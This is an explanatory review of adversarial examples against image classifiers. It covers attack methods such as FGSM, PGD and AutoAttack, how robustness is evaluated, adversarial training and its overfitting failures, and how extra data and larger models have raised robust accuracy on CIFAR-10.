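# Adversarial training and input reconstruction as defences for image classifiers

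## What is an adversarial example, and what must a defence achieve?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. With images, the change is often too small for a person to notice, but the network returns a different label, often with high confidence.

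Adversarial training and input reconstruction are two families of defence against such inputs. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the classifier while it is learning and trains it to label them correctly. A reconstruction defence puts a second learned network in front of the classifier to rebuild every incoming image, which is meant to remove the attacker's change. Adversarial training is the more widely studied and benchmarked of the two, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones.

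### Discovery and the linear explanation

By 2004, researchers had shown that small edits to a spam message could get it past a linear classifier, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to do the same to neural networks. One group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image x and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r such that the network assigned l to x + r, with all pixel values staying between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimiser. They found adversarial examples for every image they tried on every network they studied.

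Two of their observations still matter for defences. First, adversarial changes affect a network very differently from random noise. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Second, adversarial changes can transfer between networks. Changes computed against one small network caused another of a different size to misclassify 20.3% of images, while somewhat larger random noise caused no errors. An attacker can therefore do some damage without access to the target model.

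*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear functions, in which small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. For example, suppose a classifier computes one score, the weighted sum of its inputs. The input is a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each input number by at most 8/255, or about 0.031.

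If the attacker moves every number in the direction of its weight's sign, all 3,072 contributions add up, and the score rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.96. If the signs are random instead, each value moves just as far, but the contributions mostly cancel. Their typical sum grows only with the square root of 3,072, which is about 55, so the score moves by about 0.02. To match the aligned change with random signs, the attacker would have to move each value by about 1.7, which is more than the distance from black to white.

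In general, the aligned change shifts the score by εmn, where n is the number of pixels, m is the average size of a weight and ε is the largest change allowed per pixel. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if ε stays the same.

Many deep networks are made of linear pieces, and this linear explanation predicts that an image and its adversarial counterpart should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they do not, and that networks are less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This is strong evidence against the explanation as a literal description of a deep network. The arithmetic about many small aligned changes still shows why a search with gradients does so much more harm than noise, and the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from it works in practice.

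### Threat models and budgets

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal and knowledge, and what the attacker may change and by how much. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a defence's claims are often either impossible to refute or trivially false.

In most work on defences, the attacker succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, because a model that resists such an attacker also resists one who needs a particular label.

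The size of a change δ is usually measured by a norm, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest norm allowed. Two norms dominate:

- ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single pixel value. Under a budget of 8/255 the attacker may alter every value in the image, but none by more than 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.
- ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), the ordinary straight-line distance. The attacker can spread this budget thinly or spend it on a few pixels.

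The budgets depend on the dataset. Researchers have done most of this work on two collections of tiny photographs, which *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes. The larger photographs come from ImageNet, the basis of a yearly recognition contest described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) gives the size of ImageNet. For photographs, researchers customarily use the budgets of the public leaderboard set up in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020).

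| Dataset | Contents | Customary budgets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels, greyscale, 10 classes | ℓ∞ 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour images, 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes (airplane, cat, truck and so on); 10,000 of them for testing | ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Same size and number of images, 100 classes with 600 images each | ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 0.5 |
| ImageNet | More than 1.2 million photographs, 1,000 classes | ℓ∞ 4/255 |

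The MNIST budget is much larger than the others, but MNIST images are almost purely black and white, and people can still read the digits after changes of that size. A robust accuracy of 90% on MNIST is therefore almost no evidence of robustness on photographs. The two CIFAR budgets also allow changes of different sizes. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so models score higher under the ℓ2 limit.

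These thresholds are chosen so that no change within them should alter the true label. They are convenient for measuring robustness but describe real attackers poorly. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing detector in which the people evading it had cropped, masked or blurred their images and had not used optimisation. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm limits match real threats badly, but argue that a model which fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the norm-bounded problem a "toy" one but judge it still largely unsolved.

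Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, weights, training data and any defence. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals and can at most submit images and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. With a reconstruction defence, for instance, they might know the classifier but not the reconstruction network in front of it.

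### How the attacks work

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, is the aligned change of the linear example carried over to a network:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights, which stay fixed. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε scales the step to the full budget. For a linear classifier, this is the worst possible change within that budget. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a linear model classifying 3s and 7s from MNIST from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the formula only approximates the worst change, but at ε = 0.1 it still caused an error rate of 87% on CIFAR-10.

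One long step can overshoot when the loss surface curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The image after t steps is xᵗ, and α is the step size, usually well below ε. After every step, the projection Π brings the result back inside the budget. Under ℓ∞, it clips each value to within ε of the original. Under ℓ2, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to unit length. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can repeat it from other starting points and keep the best result.

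In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the inner step of a min-max form of adversarial training. To test how much the starting point matters, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar loss values, and the group conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

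This has held up fairly well for their own networks, but often not for other people's. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to two causes. One is the fixed step size, which the user may choose badly. The other is the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network assigns nearly all its probability to the correct label, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's raw output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predictions. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless but the adversarial examples remain.

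AutoAttack, their remedy, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their own steps when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy; the other uses a loss built on a ratio,

−(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the raw score of the correct class, the maximum runs over all other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so that kind of masking no longer works. (AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at chosen wrong classes in turn.) The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, ignores gradients altogether and tries random changes, watching only the output scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

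A varied set of attacks can find adversarial examples that a single attack misses. On one CIFAR-10 model with a standard accuracy of 81.3%, the cross-entropy attack alone left an apparent robust accuracy of 79.7%, while the full set reduced it to 40.2%.

### Measuring a defence

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share it labels correctly under every change within the budget. Computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and infeasible in practice for networks of any useful size. Researchers therefore run an attack and report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly.

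Such a figure is an upper bound. Suppose a classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly and an attack breaks 4,000 of those. The reported robust accuracy is 50%. But the 5,000 survivors are images on which this attack failed, and some of them may well have an adversarial example that it missed. Adding another attack can only shrink the group. (Certified methods approach the true value from the other side, by proving that no change within the budget can succeed, and their figures are often far too low.)

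Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64% to zero, while that of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47% to 44%.

AutoAttack has since become the common test. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255, so it misclassifies about a quarter of the test images, either from the start or once they are attacked. Robust accuracies measured this way are also upper bounds. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) objects that a high score under a fixed set of attacks may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, with no way to tell which, and that testing at a single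 budget does not show how accuracy falls as ε grows.

A more basic weakness of a fixed test is that its designers had never seen the defence being tested. Evaluations therefore need adaptive attacks, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as attacks constructed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of it and staying within the threat model. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows the method and lacks only the key, because methods leak. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule here and consider a test against an attacker unaware of the defence to be of very little use.

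In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing tools to circumvent all thirteen defences they had picked from leading conferences, although nearly all of these came with an adaptive evaluation by their own designers. No single attack would have worked on every defence, and they concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing.

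Testing against an informed attacker is harder for reconstruction defences than for adversarial training. An adversarially trained classifier is normally one ordinary network with usable gradients, so a standard strong attack already comes close to what an informed attacker would do. With a reconstruction defence, the attacker has to compute gradients through the reconstruction network and the classifier together. If the reconstruction network is random or has no usable gradient, the attacker also needs techniques such as BPDA (substituting the gradient of a similar function) and EOT (averaging over the random draws). The RobustBench leaderboard excludes randomised defences and those with zero gradients because no standard test of them is reliable enough. The robust accuracy published for a randomised reconstruction defence therefore usually comes from an attack its own designers assembled,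 and is not directly comparable with a leaderboard score.

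## How does training on adversarial examples make a classifier robust?

Ordinary training repeatedly computes the loss on a batch of labelled images and changes the weights slightly to lower it. Adversarial training attacks the batch first, then computes the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels. The attack has to run again for every batch because the weights keep changing, and an image that fooled the network earlier may no longer do so.

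### The first recipe

Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM in the same paper that introduced it. They minimised a mix of the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version:

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gave equal weight to the losses on original and adversarial images (α = 0.5). On MNIST, this training cut the network's error rate on FGSM images with ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel left the error rate at 86% or more, which shows that the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. Adversarial training also slightly reduced errors on unmodified digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. The paper therefore describes it partly as a regulariser, a way to stop a network from memorising its training images.

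All of these tests used the same one-step attack as the training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) also tested stronger attacks. They trained a network on ImageNet, replacing half of the images in each batch with one-step adversarial versions. This raised its accuracy from 27.2% to 74.5% under a one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. But an attack that took many small steps within the same limit cut accuracy to 3.0%, barely above the 1.8% of an ordinary network. They also tried training on many-step attacks but found no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be needed.

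### The min-max objective and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues got many-step training to work a year later. They started from a statement of the goal:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change δ can cause on one image. E is the average over images, and the outer minimum is over the network's weights θ. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it. FGSM and PGD both approximate this maximum.

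For each batch, the training loop works as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD from there for a set number of steps.
3. Compute the loss on the resulting images and update the weights once.

Unlike Goodfellow, Mądry and colleagues trained only on the attacked images. For CIFAR-10, they used seven attack steps of size 2 and let each pixel value change by at most 8, on a scale from 0 to 255.

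A pixel with a value of 100, for example, has to stay between 92 and 108. If the random start adds 3, the pixel begins at 103. If the gradient is positive for the next three steps, the value rises to 105, then 107, then 109, which the clip reduces to 108. By the fourth step, the rest of the image has changed too, and the gradient for this pixel may have turned negative. If so, the value drops to 106. Three more steps with positive gradients bring it back to 108, and the clip keeps it there. The network then trains on the image with this pixel at 108. On the next pass through the data, the image gets a new random start and the network has changed slightly, so the pixel may end up at a different value.

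Each of the seven steps needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The weight update needs one more pair. That makes eight pairs of passes per update, where ordinary training needs one, so training takes about eight times as long.

### What Danskin's theorem allows

The weight update should lower the inner maximum, but the worst change δ depends on the weights. In principle, the gradient should account for how δ changes with the weights, which this procedure does not do. Accounting for it would mean differentiating through all seven steps of the attack.

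Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, removes the need for this. If δ* is the one change that maximises the loss, then

∇_θ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

When the weights change very slightly, the worst-case loss changes in the same way as the loss at δ*. A training program can therefore find the attacked image, hold it fixed, and take a gradient step on it as it would for any other training image.

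The theorem requires a loss whose gradient varies continuously with the weights. Real networks do not meet this condition, because common components such as ReLU units, which output zero for every negative input, put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink, which seems a fair answer.

The theorem also requires the true maximum, but PGD finds only a local one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that the gradient at a wrong point can be zero, which stalls training. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region, so the update still helps against an attacker confined to that region. This guarantee is weaker than the one sought by the original objective.

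The most serious problem arises when several changes tie for the worst. Mądry and colleagues had derived a corollary stating that the gradient at any one of them still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample. To see how it can fail, suppose a model has a single weight w, and one allowed change gives a loss of 1 + w while another gives 1 − w. At w = 0, both losses are 1. The gradient for the first change is 1, so an update based on it lowers w, say to −0.1. The second loss is now 1.1, so the worst-case loss has risen. A smaller step would still raise it, but by less.

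Without ties, alternating between attack and update may still fail to converge, even for a linear classifier on simple synthetic data, as Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*.

In Mądry's experiments, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily. Latorre and colleagues also tested a corrected update rule, which made a CIFAR-10 network robust faster early in training. But PGD training did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of each layer's values), and they write that current theory cannot explain why. The theorem is a good motivation for adversarial training, but the evidence that the method works comes from experiments.

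### What PGD training achieved

Mądry and colleagues trained each of two CIFAR-10 networks in three ways. One network's layers were ten times as wide as the other's. The table gives their accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Trained on | Unmodified images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | Ordinary images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM images | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
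| Narrow | PGD images | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its standard accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, a PGD-trained network had a standard accuracy of 98.8% and an accuracy of 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. An ordinary network of the same design had a standard accuracy of 99.2% but fell to 6.4% under FGSM alone.

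Size mattered more than it does in ordinary training. PGD training cost the narrow network 13.3 points of standard accuracy and the wide one 7.9, and the wide one was also slightly more robust. Their smallest MNIST networks learned nothing at all from PGD images and put every digit in the same class, although ordinary training made them accurate. Mądry and colleagues explain this geometrically. An ordinary classifier has to draw a boundary between points, while a robust one has to draw it between boxes of width 2ε around those points, and this takes a more complicated boundary. (Later work has gained a good deal more from larger networks and more data.)

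They also examined the first layer of the adversarially trained MNIST network. Only three of its 32 filters did anything, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for every pixel below a certain brightness. If a black pixel is still below that threshold after the attacker brightens it by 0.3, the change has no effect on the rest of the network. When they built these features into a network by hand and left out the adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

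The same method does much worse on CIFAR-10, probably in part because photographs, unlike these nearly black-and-white digits, have many intermediate pixel values.

### Label leaking

Oddly, the FGSM-trained networks in the table are more accurate on attacked images than on unmodified ones (95.1% against 90.3% for the wide network).

Kurakin and colleagues had found the same thing on ImageNet. A network trained on FGSM images correctly classified 76.6% of unmodified images and 88.7% of FGSM images at 8/255. They called this label leaking. The FGSM formula uses the correct label y, and a single step turns it into a simple, predictable pattern of pixel changes. A network trained on enough of these patterns can learn to classify images largely from the pattern instead of the picture. They counted a label as leaked if the network correctly classified an adversarial image made with the true label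 but misclassified the corresponding image made without it.

To fix this, they kept the true label out of the attack and instead stepped towards the class that the network considered least likely. Accuracy was then 77.3% on unmodified images and 73.4% under attack, so the anomaly was gone. It also disappears with many-step attacks, presumably because their changes are more varied.

However, generating adversarial examples without the true label mainly corrects the measurement of robustness. The ImageNet network whose accuracy fell to 3.0% under a many-step attack had trained on examples generated this way.

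Later work treats label leaking as part of a wider problem in which the network learns to recognise the attack. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) found that once one-step training has failed, the adversarial changes carry information that helps the network recognise the image. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares this to a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes a network give a particular output whenever it appears, except that here the training attack would plant the pattern by accident.

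### Fast training and catastrophic overfitting

One-step training would still be attractive if it could be made to work, because PGD training is slow. When Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) ran Mądry's original CIFAR-10 code on their own hardware for *Fast is better than free*, it took about 83 hours.

An earlier shortcut, "free" adversarial training, computes gradients for both the pixels and the weights in each backward pass and updates both at once. It trains on each batch several times in a row so that the attack can grow stronger, and makes proportionally fewer passes through the data.

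Wong and colleagues went back to FGSM, but started from a random point within the budget of 8/255 and took a step of 10/255, slightly more than the budget, before clipping. They also sped up all three methods with general techniques such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. The table shows how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

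| Method | Pairs of passes per weight update | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Free, 8 repeats | 1 | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |

An epoch processes as many images as the training set contains, and the times per epoch match the number of passes almost exactly. Most of the reduction from 83 hours comes from the general techniques, which also cut PGD training to under 18 minutes.

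Wong and colleagues describe their FGSM training as just as effective as PGD training, but in their own results with longer runs, PGD reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while FGSM reached 46.1% in 12.

One-step training can also fail in a way that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. When they started FGSM from the unmodified image instead of a random point, the trained network had a standard accuracy of 85% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Robust accuracy was also 0.00% with a random start and a step of 16/255. In such runs the network becomes reasonably robust at first, and then within a couple of epochs its accuracy under PGD drops to zero, even on the training images. Its accuracy under FGSM stays high, so the failure doesn't show in the training loss.

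They blamed the collapse on a lack of variety in the attacks. Without a random start, FGSM changes each pixel value by exactly −ε, 0 or +ε, and the network can learn to classify correctly at those values but not in between. Consistent with this, they found that PGD's changes to the images lie more often in the interior of the budget when it attacks a collapsed network, and cluster near the edges when it attacks a healthy one. They suggested testing the network on a single training batch with a five-step PGD attack after each epoch, and stopping when the accuracy suddenly drops. Stopping early preserved a robust accuracy of 38.9% in the run that would otherwise have ended at zero.

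*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence for the same idea. The researchers took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM at other budgets. It did well at 6/255 and badly at 2/255, although the smaller change should be easier to resist. They call this epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues saw something similar in 2016, when networks trained with one fixed ε became robust only at that ε. To avoid this, they drew a random ε for each image.

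Researchers have tried many ways to prevent this collapse. N-FGSM uses stronger random noise and leaves out the clipping. GradAlign adds a penalty that keeps the loss gradient pointing the same way throughout the perturbation budget, so that one long step remains a good attack. Teymourian and colleagues measure something similar by comparing the gradient's direction at the start of the attack with its direction at the attacked image. This adds almost no computation, because training already computes nearly all of it. In one run, the two directions began to diverge about 50 batches before the collapse was visible in the accuracies. Their method, SORA, uses this measure to set the range of its random step sizes, and they report that, with the same settings, it prevented collapse on every dataset they tried.

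*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the weights instead of the attack. Pan retrained a plain FGSM network and saved a copy every 100 batches. Between two consecutive copies, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while standard accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A network using a running average of the weights over recent training kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout. Pan also tested networks on the straight line between the averaged weights and the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, but about three quarters of the robust accuracy disappeared. If the loss is nearly flat in that direction, nothing in training pushes the weights back.

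Pan's fix is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy on held-out images attacked with PGD drops more than 8 points below its best. This needs extra loss terms to keep the average robust, and it does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually collapses too. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the resets and none of four with them. Four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved, since Pan notes that no collapses in four runs with resets is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

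The other figures below come from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares more than twenty fast methods using the same networks and settings and no extra data. They are all robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255. LIET (2025) tries to remove label information from the attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% |
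| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% |
| Pan's resets | 50.5% | 27.2% |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% |

The best fast methods now match PGD training with averaged weights in roughly half the time or less (0.7 to 1.05 hours per run, compared with about 2 for PGD). The differences among these fast methods are small, and Pan co-wrote both LIET and the benchmark, so their exact ranking may not be reliable. The random-start FGSM result also varied by more than 5 points between runs on CIFAR-10.

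### Robust overfitting

PGD training can also fail, though more slowly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continuing adversarial training for too long reduces robust accuracy on test images, whereas in ordinary training test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, about halfway through training. It then declined to 48.6%, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

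| Dataset | Budget (ℓ∞) | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

These are accuracies under PGD, so AutoAttack would probably give lower ones. Under ℓ2 budgets, the loss was smaller on the three small-image datasets (1 to 6 points) but even larger on ImageNet.

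The remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training and kept the version of the network that scored highest. With a smaller network, this gave a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, close to the 53.3% that was the best at any point in training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used a similar rule in 2014, choosing how long to train by the error on adversarial validation images.

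Early stopping accounted for much of the progress that had been credited to better algorithms. TRADES, a method with a different loss, had seemed a clear advance on PGD training, but its reported robust accuracy of 56.6% came from a network saved partway through training. With the same architecture and test attack, plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7%.

Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, and none did better than early stopping on its own. Penalties on large weights left the final robust accuracy at 47% or less. Masking out part of each image (cutout) gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images (mixup) gave 50.9%. With smoother learning rate schedules, robust accuracy still declined, but more smoothly. Larger networks were more robust, but their robust accuracy also declined. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images gave a clear improvement,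 reaching 59.8%.

The cause of robust overfitting is still unclear. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that the network first learns features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, and later loses them in favour of features specific to one class. The paper's measurements also show an almost complete loss of shared features after catastrophic overfitting. The proposal fits both failures, but shared features and robustness could decline together without one causing the other.

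*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) studies the related problem of predicting a number instead of a class. It proves that methods that fit their training data too closely cannot gain robustness at the best possible rate as data grows. Its simulations also suggest stopping training considerably earlier than would be best for ordinary accuracy.

Newer training methods have not removed the problem. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes it as a central failure of adversarial training and says that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve it. Muon, a recent alternative to the usual rule for updating weights, speeds up the early and middle stages of adversarial training. However, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) finds that robust accuracy can still decline late in training, and recommends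 early stopping based on robust accuracy on held-out images.

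## How far have more data and larger models taken adversarial training?

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured with AutoAttack at 8/255, rose from 44% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues to 75% in 2024. The table shows the main steps but leaves out networks trained on extra real photographs. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) collects the figures for 2020 to 2023.

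| Year | Main change | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | PGD training | 44% |
| 2020 | Early stopping | 53.4% |
| 2020 | Much larger network | 57.1% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated training images | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | 70.7% |
| 2024 | More generated images, better matched to network size | 73.7% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse, a change made after training | 75.3% |

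The networks that reached 57.1%, 66.1% and 70.7% share one architecture, WRN-70-16, a wide residual network with 70 layers and 267 million weights. Size therefore can't explain the 13.6-point gap between the first and the last. The later two trained for ten times as many epochs, and the extra images made that longer training beneficial. Rice and colleagues had shown that long training on the original images alone lowers robust accuracy.

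### Why robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) began *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* with the observation that a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified nearly all attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images, which it had not seen in training.

To find out how many examples robustness requires, they studied a much simpler problem. Each example is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes, centred on θ and −θ. Each number in θ has a size of about 1, and every example is its class centre plus Gaussian noise. The classifier flips the signs of the training examples from the second class, averages all the training examples, and uses the result w as its weights. It classifies a new example x by the sign of w · x.

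Suppose d is 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.7. With one training example, a new example scores on average about 3,072 in favour of its true class, give or take about 790, so the classifier is almost always right. An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.5 can shift the score by up to 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Because w is a single noisy example, its weights have an average size of about 3.1, so the best attack shifts the score by about 4,700, which is enough to reverse nearly every decision.

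With ten training examples, much of the noise in w averages out. The weights shrink to an average size of about 1.25, the attack shifts the score by only about 1,900, and the classifier is usually still correct. Errors in the weights do little harm on ordinary examples because they mostly cancel, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once.

Schmidt and colleagues proved the general result that, in a setting where one example is enough for 99% standard accuracy, the number needed for 99% robust accuracy grows in proportion to ε²√d. They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, any classifier's expected robust accuracy is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. This is because the attacker can estimate the class centre from the same training data and subtract it from each new example, which makes the two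 classes look alike to anyone with only that data.

The theorem does not give the amount of training data needed for photographs, which are not distributed like two Gaussian clouds. But in experiments on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images, standard accuracy also levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

The number of examples needed also depends on the type of data. If every input value is either −1 or +1, rounding the input undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough. The brightness thresholds that Mądry's MNIST network learned work similarly. Building such thresholds into an MNIST network from the start greatly reduced the number of images it needed, but doing the same for CIFAR-10 made no noticeable difference.

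### Unlabelled photographs

Labelling hundreds of thousands of extra images is expensive, but robustness may not require it. A robust classifier has to give the same answer for an image and its slightly changed copies, and checking that takes no label. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in Schmidt's Gaussian problem the additional examples can all be unlabelled. Their method for real images, robust self-training, has three steps:

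1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled ones.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

For the last step they used the TRADES loss:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

The first term is the usual loss on the original image, and it is the only term that uses the label. The second term, weighted by β, is the largest difference that any allowed change to the image can make to the network's predicted probabilities p, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

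"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" added 500,000 images to the CIFAR-10 training set, using a classifier to pick suitable ones from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Robust accuracy rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, and standard accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. The paper measured robustness with PGD and similar attacks, so AutoAttack would give lower robust accuracy. Ordinary training on the same extra images gave 96.4% standard accuracy but zero robust accuracy, so the images improve robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

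On SVHN, training with 531,000 extra images without their labels still improved results by 4 to 10 points. Restoring the true labels added at most 1 point more.

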